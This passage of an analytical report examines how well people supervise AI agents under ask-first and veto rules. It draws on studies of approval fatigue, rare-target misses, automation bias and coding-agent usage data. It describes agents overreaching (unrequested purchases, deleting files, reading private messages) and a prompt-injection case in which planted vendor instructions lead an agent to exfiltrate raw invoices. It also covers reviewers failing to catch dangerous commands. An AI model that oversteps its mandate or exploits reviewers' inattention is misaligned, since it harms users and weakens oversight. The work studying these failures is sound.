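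The trial measured how strongly a recommendation influences a person who is present and taking part, which matters under both ask-first and proceed-unless-vetoed. It did not compare the two rules. The 86% is also not an error rate, because both options were reasonable and following the agent was not a mistake. The figure therefore can't be used for d, the detection rate in the formulas.

Following an agent can be a good policy when it is usually right. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as possible scams and gives a verdict on each. Security analysts who worked with it reached verdicts that were 77% more accurate than those of a control group, and found up to 6.5 times as many real scams per minute. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. But the task is closer to a reviewer's than anything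 in the donor or pension research, because the analysts judged a stream of cases that had right answers. The recommendations in the Anthropic trial were chosen by coin flip and so contained no information, but the phishing agent's verdicts evidently contained a good deal, and analysts would have done worse if they had ignored them.

### The default inside a request

A request for approval usually proposes one action. The user can approve it without thinking of an alternative, but any other result takes more work. So even under ask-first, a user who is present but busy will tend to approve.

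The strength of that pull depends on how the agent words the request. In the photo-storage case, the agent could write, "I recommend cancelling the older account, which will save you $120 a year. Approve?" It could instead write, "You pay for two photo-storage accounts. Should I cancel the older one, cancel the newer one or keep both?" The second version has no recommended answer and makes the user compare the options. But the agent has still chosen those options, and neither version prompts the user to check for photographs. It would be more useful to ask, "Does the older account hold any files that you don't have elsewhere?" Only the user can answer that, and a reflexive yes would keep the account open.

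KIberblick reports two suggestions from the trial's researchers: that agents give the best argument for each option, or that they ask for the person's view before offering their own. Turner recommends putting a similar request in a coding agent's standing instructions file, so that the agent points out its choices and explains why a competent analyst might choose differently. Any of these would take the reviewer more time, and holding back a recommendation also deprives the reviewer of what the agent knows. A reliable verdict is useful at the start when the question has a factual answer, such as whether a suspicious email is a scam. When the answer depends on what the user wants, as with a choice between two defensible methods, the agent should probably ask first and recommend afterwards.

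A neutral question won't help a user who has no view. When Virginia required people to state whether they would be organ donors, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. An agent that asks open questions will sometimes get the equivalent reply, "whatever you think is best", and then the agent's own preference determines the outcome.

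## What happens to reviewers who must approve every action

Under an ask-first rule, a coding agent can make dozens or hundreds of approval requests in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that answering so many leads to approval fatigue over time. Psychologists have studied two mechanisms that could cause it. *Habituation* means that people respond less to a signal that keeps recurring, which lowers the share of requests that a reviewer really reads (a in the formulas). The *low-prevalence effect* means that people miss a target more often when targets are rare, which lowers the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches in the requests they do read (d).

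### Repeated prompts

Security researchers encountered habituation to browser warnings and app permission requests long before agents existed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) summarise that research in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. How well a browser warning worked depended heavily on its design.

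Some developers say they stop paying close attention to agents' permission requests, much as doctors do with medication alerts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but found that the requests were all alike and said, "after that, I stopped caring". About a third of the survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time.

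If the last hundred requests were fine, the next one probably is too, so approving it with little scrutiny is somewhat reasonable. But a harmful request may look like all the others. Approving a routine-looking prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever the script contains.

That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some reports involved both. Because all 290 reports involve damage, they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to it.

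Users often turn off approval prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Requiring approval too often may therefore result in no review at all.

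### Rare targets

Even a reviewer who looks at every request can miss a harmful one. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search for targets in images somewhat like luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had people search for tools among toys, birds and fruit, and misses rose from 10% to 31% as the tools became rare.

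After many images without a target, people give up on each one sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the second change as a shift in the decision criterion. People can distinguish targets from other objects as well as before, but they lean towards answering "absent". Misses go up and false alarms usually go down.

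A reviewer's d and f would therefore both fall. If threats had been rare in the browser game discussed earlier, the players would probably have caught a smaller share of them and blocked fewer safe commands. The estimate of 30 safe commands blocked for each threat caught held both rates constant, so it could be too high or too low.

Expertise offers limited protection against missing rare targets. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on research by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, says that participants missed 30% of cancers when cancers were as rare as in typical clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. But Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence. They note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, whereas airport screeners spend three to five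 seconds on a bag. Clicking through an agent's prompts is probably more like screening bags.

Harmful actions also come in many kinds, each rarer than harmful actions as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a luggage-screening game spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who is alert to commands that delete files may be much less ready for one that makes a private folder public.

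The effect of feedback on a reviewer is less clear. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues discuss, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Nobody tells a reviewer whether each decision was right, but a long run of approvals after which nothing breaks is a kind of feedback, and it favours approving the next request.

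These experiments mostly used pictures, so the exact percentages don't carry over to reading commands.

### The study of 1,053 testers

The 13.6% figure in the earlier examples comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

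Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that the automated reviewer missed, which brings the combined share to 89.6%, so human review added almost nothing to the automated check on these commands.

Testers caught about 17% of swapped prompts early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't simply harder to recognise. But each tester saw only one swapped prompt, so the decline is a difference between groups of people, not a change measured in the same people as they tired. Testers who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth, which would explain some of the drop unless the vendor adjusted for it.

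Testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early on, when they had seen relatively few prompts. Fatigue made their reviewing worse, but the low initial rate matters more than the decline.

Anthropic also reports that, in real use, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click reflexively, though sensible proposals could also explain it. The rejected plans show at least that users are willing to say no to Claude. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and concerns something the user has an opinion about. A user can easily have views on how to restructure a login page but none on a command that lists the files in a folder.

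The 13.6% figure may not reflect how ordinary users would perform. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than someone whose own database was at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the swapped command was blatant and unrelated to their work, which should have made them do better than ordinary users. A harmful command that an agent itself proposes will usually fit the task, so it will be harder to notice.

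Anthropic also had a product change to justify, since it published the result in the announcement that made the automated reviewer the default in Claude Code. The programmer Simon Willison recalls that a month earlier, when asked how Anthropic ran Claude Code safely, an employee promised evaluations and already said that the risks were far lower than with the average human reviewer. The test also suited the automated reviewer, which Anthropic designed to block destructive and irreversible commands. Software does much worse on actions that merely exceed the user's request. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the checkers in three coding agents wrongly approved 54% to 93% of such actions. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for its own experiment, so the 89% doesn't show how often the automated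 reviewer blocked actions it should have allowed.

Still, these flaws would have to be very large to change the finding that human reviewers miss most dangerous commands. With more than a thousand testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. The true catch rate would have to be nearly four times the measured one for people to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

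Weaker evidence from real work also supports this. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, and they may well keep manual approval for riskier work. If so, sessions with manual approval would contain more of these actions however well users reviewed them.

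### A simulated day with an assistant

People did far better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which had 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a scripted day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, such as booking an airport ride, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass.

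One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the required actions through, so in the formulas d was about 0.6 and f about 0.06. Those rates probably wouldn't hold if only 1% of actions were harmful, since overreach made up 39% of the actions this group saw. If they did hold, reading requests would be worthwhile once a harmful action did about ten times as much harm as a good one did good.

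For a second group of 44, a model allowed eight actions automatically and passed ten to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The ten included all seven overreach actions, so people decided every one of them in both groups, and the narrow difference between the groups doesn't show that people did better than software. The second group saw fewer prompts, and a larger share of them deserved a refusal, yet its members refused no more often. In a session this short, fewer prompts evidently didn't make participants more attentive.

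A third group of 35 set standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, mostly because they had decided so little in advance. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision to them during the day, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

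| Overreach action | Approved when every action needed approval | Approved after automated review | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
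| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column leaves out people who had chosen "never" or "allow" for that kind of action. Those most opposed to an action could forbid it in advance, so the people who still received a request were probably more willing to agree. This sorting can't explain why the third group blocked less in total, because that total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, "allow" rules let through only 15, and participants approved the other 133 themselves. Yan's data don't show why they were so willing. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

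People also sometimes approve actions they had earlier rejected. Before the simulated day, participants judged examples of what an assistant might do. In 56 cases, someone in the third group who had answered "never" to an example later received a request for the matching overreach action under an "ask" rule. They approved 24 of these requests. Some may have reconsidered once they saw the details, which is one purpose of asking. Either way, an "ask" rule gives less protection than the same person's stated preferences would suggest.

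### Why one group caught 14% and another 60%

The number of prompts explains little of the gap between the two studies' results. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50. But Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, so most of the gap existed before they had seen many prompts.

The people without software expertise did better, so expertise doesn't explain the difference either, at least not in the expected direction. Their question was easier, because anyone can understand "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" and decide whether they want one, while a tester had to work out what a shell command would do. The type of harm also differed. Overreach in Yan's study was partly a matter of taste, and almost everyone approved the call to the airport, which few people would consider harmful. Excluding that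 call, the first group blocked 68%.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so even an attentive reviewer can't see the problem in the request itself.

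Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw its exact details approved 43%. A third group, which was also shown the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, approved 33%. A fourth group saw the same facts in a different arrangement, with one sentence stating what the action would do given the earlier steps, and approved 24%. The final improvement could be chance, because each group had only 20 people. The overall trend is more convincing, but decisions also took longer. The typical decision took 33 seconds with the fullest display and 16 with the barest, so a hundred requests would take about 55 minutes instead of 27.

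Volunteers who saw the barest prompt still refused 45% of the unsafe requests, about three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks, but wording alone probably can't explain the gap. The remaining difference is that half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe and judging them was the volunteers' whole job, while the testers were busy with other work and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Most people who use coding agents are in the testers' position, so the testers' 13.6% is probably the better guide for them. Yan's 59.6% may apply to an assistant that asks rarely, in plain language, about things the user cares about.

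### Pilots and developers

Even reviewers who know the system well and have a lot at stake can fail. Airline pilots generally prefer management by consent, mainly because it keeps them in control, although fewer want it when they are busy and the task isn't critical. Olson and Sarter studied thirty Boeing 757 pilots who received air traffic control instructions that conflicted with each other or that the aircraft's automation carried out incorrectly. The pilots often missed these problems, especially under time pressure, and so didn't stop what the automation proposed. They did worst when the automation misapplied an instruction, and were most likely to miss the conflict when it did more than they expected.

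In an AI agent, that would be called overreach. Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Boredom doesn't explain them, since each pilot flew only eight descents. A person who approves "descend to 10,000 feet" has a particular manoeuvre in mind and checks the proposal against it, rather than against everything else the automation might do. A user who approves "tidy the project folder" does much the same.

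Developers say they give some permission requests more attention than others. Of the respondents Salerno and colleagues asked, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. More than three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This policy is sensible only if people can carry it out. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they faced, so a reviewer who is skimming may not notice that a request needs a closer look.

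Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about the same habits, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the code that agents wrote were almost as likely to do this as the rest (61% against 67%, a difference that could be chance). Code can be reviewed later, but that review may miss a command that deleted a file or sent one elsewhere, because the command may leave no trace in the code.

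Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some of these developers may watch the agent and interrupt it instead of studying each prompt. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also reviewed the agents' remaining requests less closely.

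Both surveys rely on self-reports, and approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it isn't a mistake. The surveys are useful mainly for ruling out easy remedies. Neither telling developers about past incidents nor choosing people who are careful with code is likely to fix poor reviewing.

### Attempts to keep reviewers alert

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, mostly without success. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Filming people as they search makes them better overall but doesn't shrink the effect. Showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at doesn't help, and forcing them to wait before they answer doesn't eliminate the effect. Making reviewers wait five seconds before they can click a confirm button would therefore probably achieve less than its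 designers hope.

Letting people correct an answer looks more promising. Fleck and Mitroff gave half of their 20 participants a key that reversed their previous response. When targets were rare, participants with the key missed 10% of them, compared with 31% for those without it. Many of the misses were apparently slips: people saw the target just after pressing "absent". An agent could hold an approved action for a few seconds so the reviewer can cancel it, but this won't help a reviewer who never read the request. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* also cites later work in which the chance to correct an answer made only a marginal difference when the search was difficult.

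Airports sometimes project a fake weapon into the scanned image of a passenger's bag and tell the screener afterwards. Becker and colleagues tested the idea by mixing 50 planted targets, each followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary searches, and people found more of the real targets. A coding agent could plant fake dangerous commands in the same way, much as Anthropic's vendor did once per tester. But when participants had to look for two kinds of target, they improved mainly at finding the kind that the researchers planted more often. Planting commands that delete files might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a leaked password. At the rate used in the experiment, the reviewer would also have a fifth more prompts to answer.

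Asking earlier may be more useful. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent confirm a task's goal and scope before starting, rather than only seeking approval for individual actions. Users already push back on plans far more often than on commands, and most of the interventions that developers described in the survey concerned an agent that had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they asked. Users can catch those problems in a plan, but not a harmful command that the agent only comes up with later, so the few actions that nobody could undo still need to be checked.

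## What happens to reviewers who only step in to object

Even a reviewer who clicks "approve" on everything sees, fifty times a day, that the agent is about to act. Under proceed-unless-vetoed, the reviewer can leave every notice unopened, and this will usually turn out fine because most proposals are sound. The job changes from answering questions to monitoring a process that rarely needs help and deciding when to intervene. In the formulas, v and d depend on how well people do this.

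### Watching a reliable machine

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint echoes late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell within the first half hour of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

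A veto notice stays in the inbox, so the reviewer doesn't have to be looking at the right moment, as Mackworth's subjects did to catch a double jump of the clock hand. Mackworth's result applies better to someone who watches a coding agent's log scroll past and intends to interrupt if anything looks wrong.

A more common problem is *complacency*, or checking an automated system too rarely because it usually works. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people a simulated flight in which they had to keep a target centred and manage the fuel. Automation monitored the engine gauges, and participants had to catch any faults it missed. They caught about 33% of those faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept switching between high and low. People who had only the engine gauges to watch did well under both conditions, so the low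 figure came from divided attention, not an inability to see the faults.

Users of agents nearly always have something else to do, which is why they delegated the task. They also mostly see the agent perform reliably, because users would soon abandon one that often failed in obvious ways. Checking a reliable agent less often can be reasonable, provided that no action described in an unopened notice could do serious damage.

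### Unflagged problems and wrong advice

People make two kinds of error when they rely on an automated aid. An *omission error* is failing to respond to a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A *commission error* is following the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment they published in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They tracked a moving circle with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map never did.

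The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one participant followed none.

Even so, the aid improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, but they made many more mistakes in the few cases where the aid failed. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much harm those mistakes cause, just as the choice between the two defaults depends on H and B.

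Participants relied on the aid even though they underrated it, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain these errors. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though a correlation among 39 people can't show which came first.

Both errors can occur under either default. If the subscription agent's message doesn't mention that cancelling the account erases its files, a user who fails to ask about them makes an omission error. If the message wrongly states that the account is empty, a user who believes it makes a commission error. The user has to click to make either mistake under ask-first, but can make both by doing nothing under proceed-unless-vetoed. Skitka's students followed wrong advice about two thirds of the time, even though they had to press a button to follow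 it. People would probably let at least as many wrong proposals through when agreeing takes no effort.

### What training and experience leave unchanged

An obvious remedy is to warn people, which Skitka tested in a second experiment with 48 students working alone and 96 working in pairs. The researchers told some participants that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

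None of this significantly affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Adding a second person didn't help either, even though both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring. Teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but telling them that they must check, or showing them the word "Verify", had no significant effect. Sending an agent's notices to two colleagues instead of one may therefore add less protection than it seems to, because each can assume that the other is reading them.

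In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices when several tasks compete for attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and judged that training and instructions can't prevent it. Skitka's training did reduce it, cutting commission errors by about a third. That would be well worth having if it lasted, but participants still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six.

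Language models seem to lead people to make similar errors even when they have learned about the risk. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use such models and evaluate their output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. These doctors' diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received only correct suggestions.

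The trial had no group without suggestions, so it compares the harm of wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. Its result agrees with the 2026 trial in which specialists mostly adopted whichever method Claude Code favoured. But participants in both trials had to give their own answer, so the trials are better evidence about commission errors than about whether people notice a problem when they don't have to respond.

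### Too early to justify, too late to carry out

A reviewer who notices something odd still has to decide whether to object. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting pilots choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers stepping in only in exceptional situations. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) asked four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to try out this role.

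The six gathered around a picture of a radar screen that showed two crossing streams of traffic. One pilot had just reported starting to climb when the aircraft's radio and altitude reporting failed. Nobody could tell how high the aircraft was or where it would go. Its flight plan led to the airline's home base, but the pilot might prefer to land at the nearest suitable airport.

One controller proposed taking control of all incoming aircraft. Others objected that this would cause a "mad scramble" and space the aircraft more widely than necessary. The next idea was to have every pilot announce each manoeuvre before making it, which is close to the notice an agent sends under proceed-unless-vetoed. A controller replied that someone busy with an emergency would have no use for a stream of such messages. Taking control of only the leading aircraft might steer them into the ones behind. A general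 warning would help little when nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

The participants had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much control to take from each. They agreed on none of these, partly because each decision limited the others. Early on, nobody knew which aircraft the problem would affect, so an intervention had to cover many of them and was disruptive and hard to justify. Waiting would show which aircraft mattered, but it would leave controllers little time to give those few aircraft detailed instructions. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind and argue that training and experience can't remove it.

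Suppose a user watches an agent reorganise a shared drive and sees it move a folder of contracts somewhere strange. Objecting seems fussy, since the agent may be about to move the folder somewhere better. Twenty minutes later the user is sure the agent has misunderstood, but half the files have moved and colleagues have started saving work in the new folders. Stopping the agent at that point leaves the drive in a worse state than either the old arrangement or the finished one.

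A veto window removes part of this problem because the reviewer decides before the action begins. It works less well when harm builds up over several actions, each of which looked reasonable in its own notice.

Dekker and Woods think that having software decide when to call the person in only shifts the problem to whoever sets the alarm's threshold, who tends to set it too low or too high. A threshold that is too low alerts people before there is anything meaningful to judge, and one that is too high alerts them when the situation is already deteriorating. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine continuously report how much difficulty it is having with the work. For example, a coding agent could report that it is on its fourth attempt to make a test pass, and the user might then look in before it proposes deleting the test.

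Experience may even be misleading. Controllers tend to intervene earlier after a narrow escape. But when they intervene early, they can't tell whether they needed to, so they may gradually go back to waiting longer, until the next narrow escape. Similarly, a user who vetoes an agent's action doesn't find out what the action would have done.

The exercise was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a difficult incident. They didn't test a system in which aircraft needed the controller's consent, so the exercise can't show that consent would have worked better. But the participants had no time limit, while real controllers would have had to make the same decisions in minutes. Related exercises with thunderstorms, turbulence and a loss of cabin pressure also showed that the three decisions depended on each other.

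### Consent and veto compared directly

Two drone experiments tested both management by consent, where the automation acts only if the operator approves, and management by exception, where it acts unless the operator objects. In one of them, in 2002, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper had twelve people search for targets with one, two or four simulated aircraft. The operators either flew the aircraft themselves or used one of these two kinds of control. The automation's advice was always right for half of the participants and right 95% of the time for the other half. Management by consent performed better than both manual control and management by exception.

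The other experiment had more mixed results. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell compared four levels of automated support for operators who each managed four highly autonomous aircraft and had limited time to destroy a set of targets. At the highest level, management by exception, operators did best on several measures of performance, but they also showed signs of automation bias, and their aircraft destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often.

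These results can be reconciled. Letting actions go ahead unless the reviewer objects saves time on every good action, which matters most when one person has several urgent tasks. The harm comes in the few cases where the automation is wrong. The veto can therefore perform better on average across the whole mission even if it produces more of the worst errors.

According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, full automation is often best for rigid tasks that need no flexible judgement and seldom fail, but the right level is much less obvious when conditions keep changing. Most of the work people give to language-model agents changes from one request to the next. Ruff's result is a reason to prefer consent for such work, but it rests on only twelve people, and the drone operators had far less to read than a user whose agent explains itself in paragraphs.

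### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three crew members.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The system's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery also received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path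 changed.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. At that ratio, a system that mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would produce about as many false alarms as correct detections. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

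The official account of the Tornado doesn't quite support treating these deaths as a failure of the veto. The missile crew carried out the launch themselves, so the system formally had their consent. They could have waited, but their doctrine and training discouraged it. The case is therefore less useful for deciding which default is safer than for showing how little either protects people when an organisation teaches its reviewers to trust the machine and gives them a minute to disagree. A company that measures staff by how fast they clear an agent's requests would teach them much the same lesson.

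### Do experienced users supervise better?

Evidence from coding agents is more favourable to monitoring. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets both trends as a change in how users supervise Claude. New users can stop an action at the approval prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

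That may well be right, but part of the increase could occur even if no one became more attentive. A user who has turned off approval prompts can stop an action only by interrupting, so interruptions should rise as more sessions run without approval. Suppose interruption rates depended only on whether approval was on, not on the user's experience. If users interrupted 21% of turns in sessions without approval and 1% in the rest, increasing the share of sessions without approval from 20% to 40% would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, assuming all sessions have the same number of turns.

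A gap that large seems unlikely. If users interrupted three times as often when approval was off, the same change would raise the overall rate from 5% to only about 6.4%, which is roughly a third of the increase. The rest would need another cause. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which require more human input. It also notes that Claude Code required approval by default, so some of the shift may reflect the product's design.

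Other causes are possible. The rates are per turn, and a turn can contain one action or hundreds. If experienced users give Claude longer jobs, they could interrupt more turns while stopping a smaller share of its actions. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since those who disliked the tool or had little use for it will have left.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. Most turns probably need no correction, so this alone isn't a sign of neglect, but it means we can learn little from the rise from 5% to 9% about the turns that matter most. Besides the reasons mentioned earlier, users interrupted because they had already received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed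 the requirements (5%), which suggests they were engaged more than alert to danger.

A count of interventions is hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have been paying less attention, but Claude probably just needed less help. Since the count can fall even when supervision is good, a rising count doesn't prove that supervision is good. A direct test would compare the share of harmful actions users stop on similar tasks with approval on and off.

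Supervision also seems to decrease as tasks become more complex. Among agents that customers built with Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude Code compensates to some extent by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as users interrupted it. But this depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, so it won't stop to ask about a request it has confidently misunderstood.

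Much of the correcting may happen after the agent has finished. *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026) collected sessions from developers who had agreed to share their work on public software projects. The developers pushed back in 44% of turns, counting corrections and reports of failures as well as interruptions, and only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in their commits. These developers were clearly not accepting whatever the agent gave them. The pushback rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 9%, because the users differ and it counts more kinds of response.

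Software is unusually easy to supervise this way because developers can test an agent's code, compare it with the previous version and reject it before anyone uses it. Where checking the output requires as much expertise as producing it, Anthropic expects the shift from approving to monitoring to be slower or to take another form. It also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its wider sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A reviewer has to object to those before the agent acts, but may still be able to repair a mistake in the rest after noticing it an hour late.

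## How long a veto window must be, and what can break it

Under proceed-unless-vetoed, a reviewer's silence is evidence of agreement only if the notice reached the reviewer, the reviewer understood it and had enough time left to judge the action, and an objection would have stopped the action.

How much an agent can learn from silence depends heavily on the first condition, that the reviewer reads the notice in time. Suppose 1% of an agent's proposals are harmful, and a reviewer who reads a notice stops two thirds of the harmful actions and a fifth of the good ones, roughly as players did in the browser game. If the reviewer reads 90% of notices in time, an action that draws no objection has about a 0.5% chance of being harmful, half the original rate. If the reviewer reads only 5% in time, the chance is still 0.98%, so the agent learns almost nothing by waiting.

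### The chance of seeing a notice in time

Suppose a person checks messages at random moments, with an average gap of m between checks. The chance of no check in a very short interval dt is 1 − dt/m. Multiplying these chances across a window of length T gives e^(−T/m), so the chance that the person checks at least once before the window closes is

1 − e^(−T/m)

If someone checks at random times, every ten minutes on average, a 30-second veto window gives them about a 5% chance of seeing the notice before the window closes. The window must be about 23 minutes long to give them a 90% chance.

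| Average gap between checks | Seen within 30 seconds | Seen within an hour | Window needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5% | 99.8% | 23 minutes |
| 2 hours | 0.4% | 39% | 4.6 hours |
| 1 day | under 0.1% | 4% | 2.3 days |

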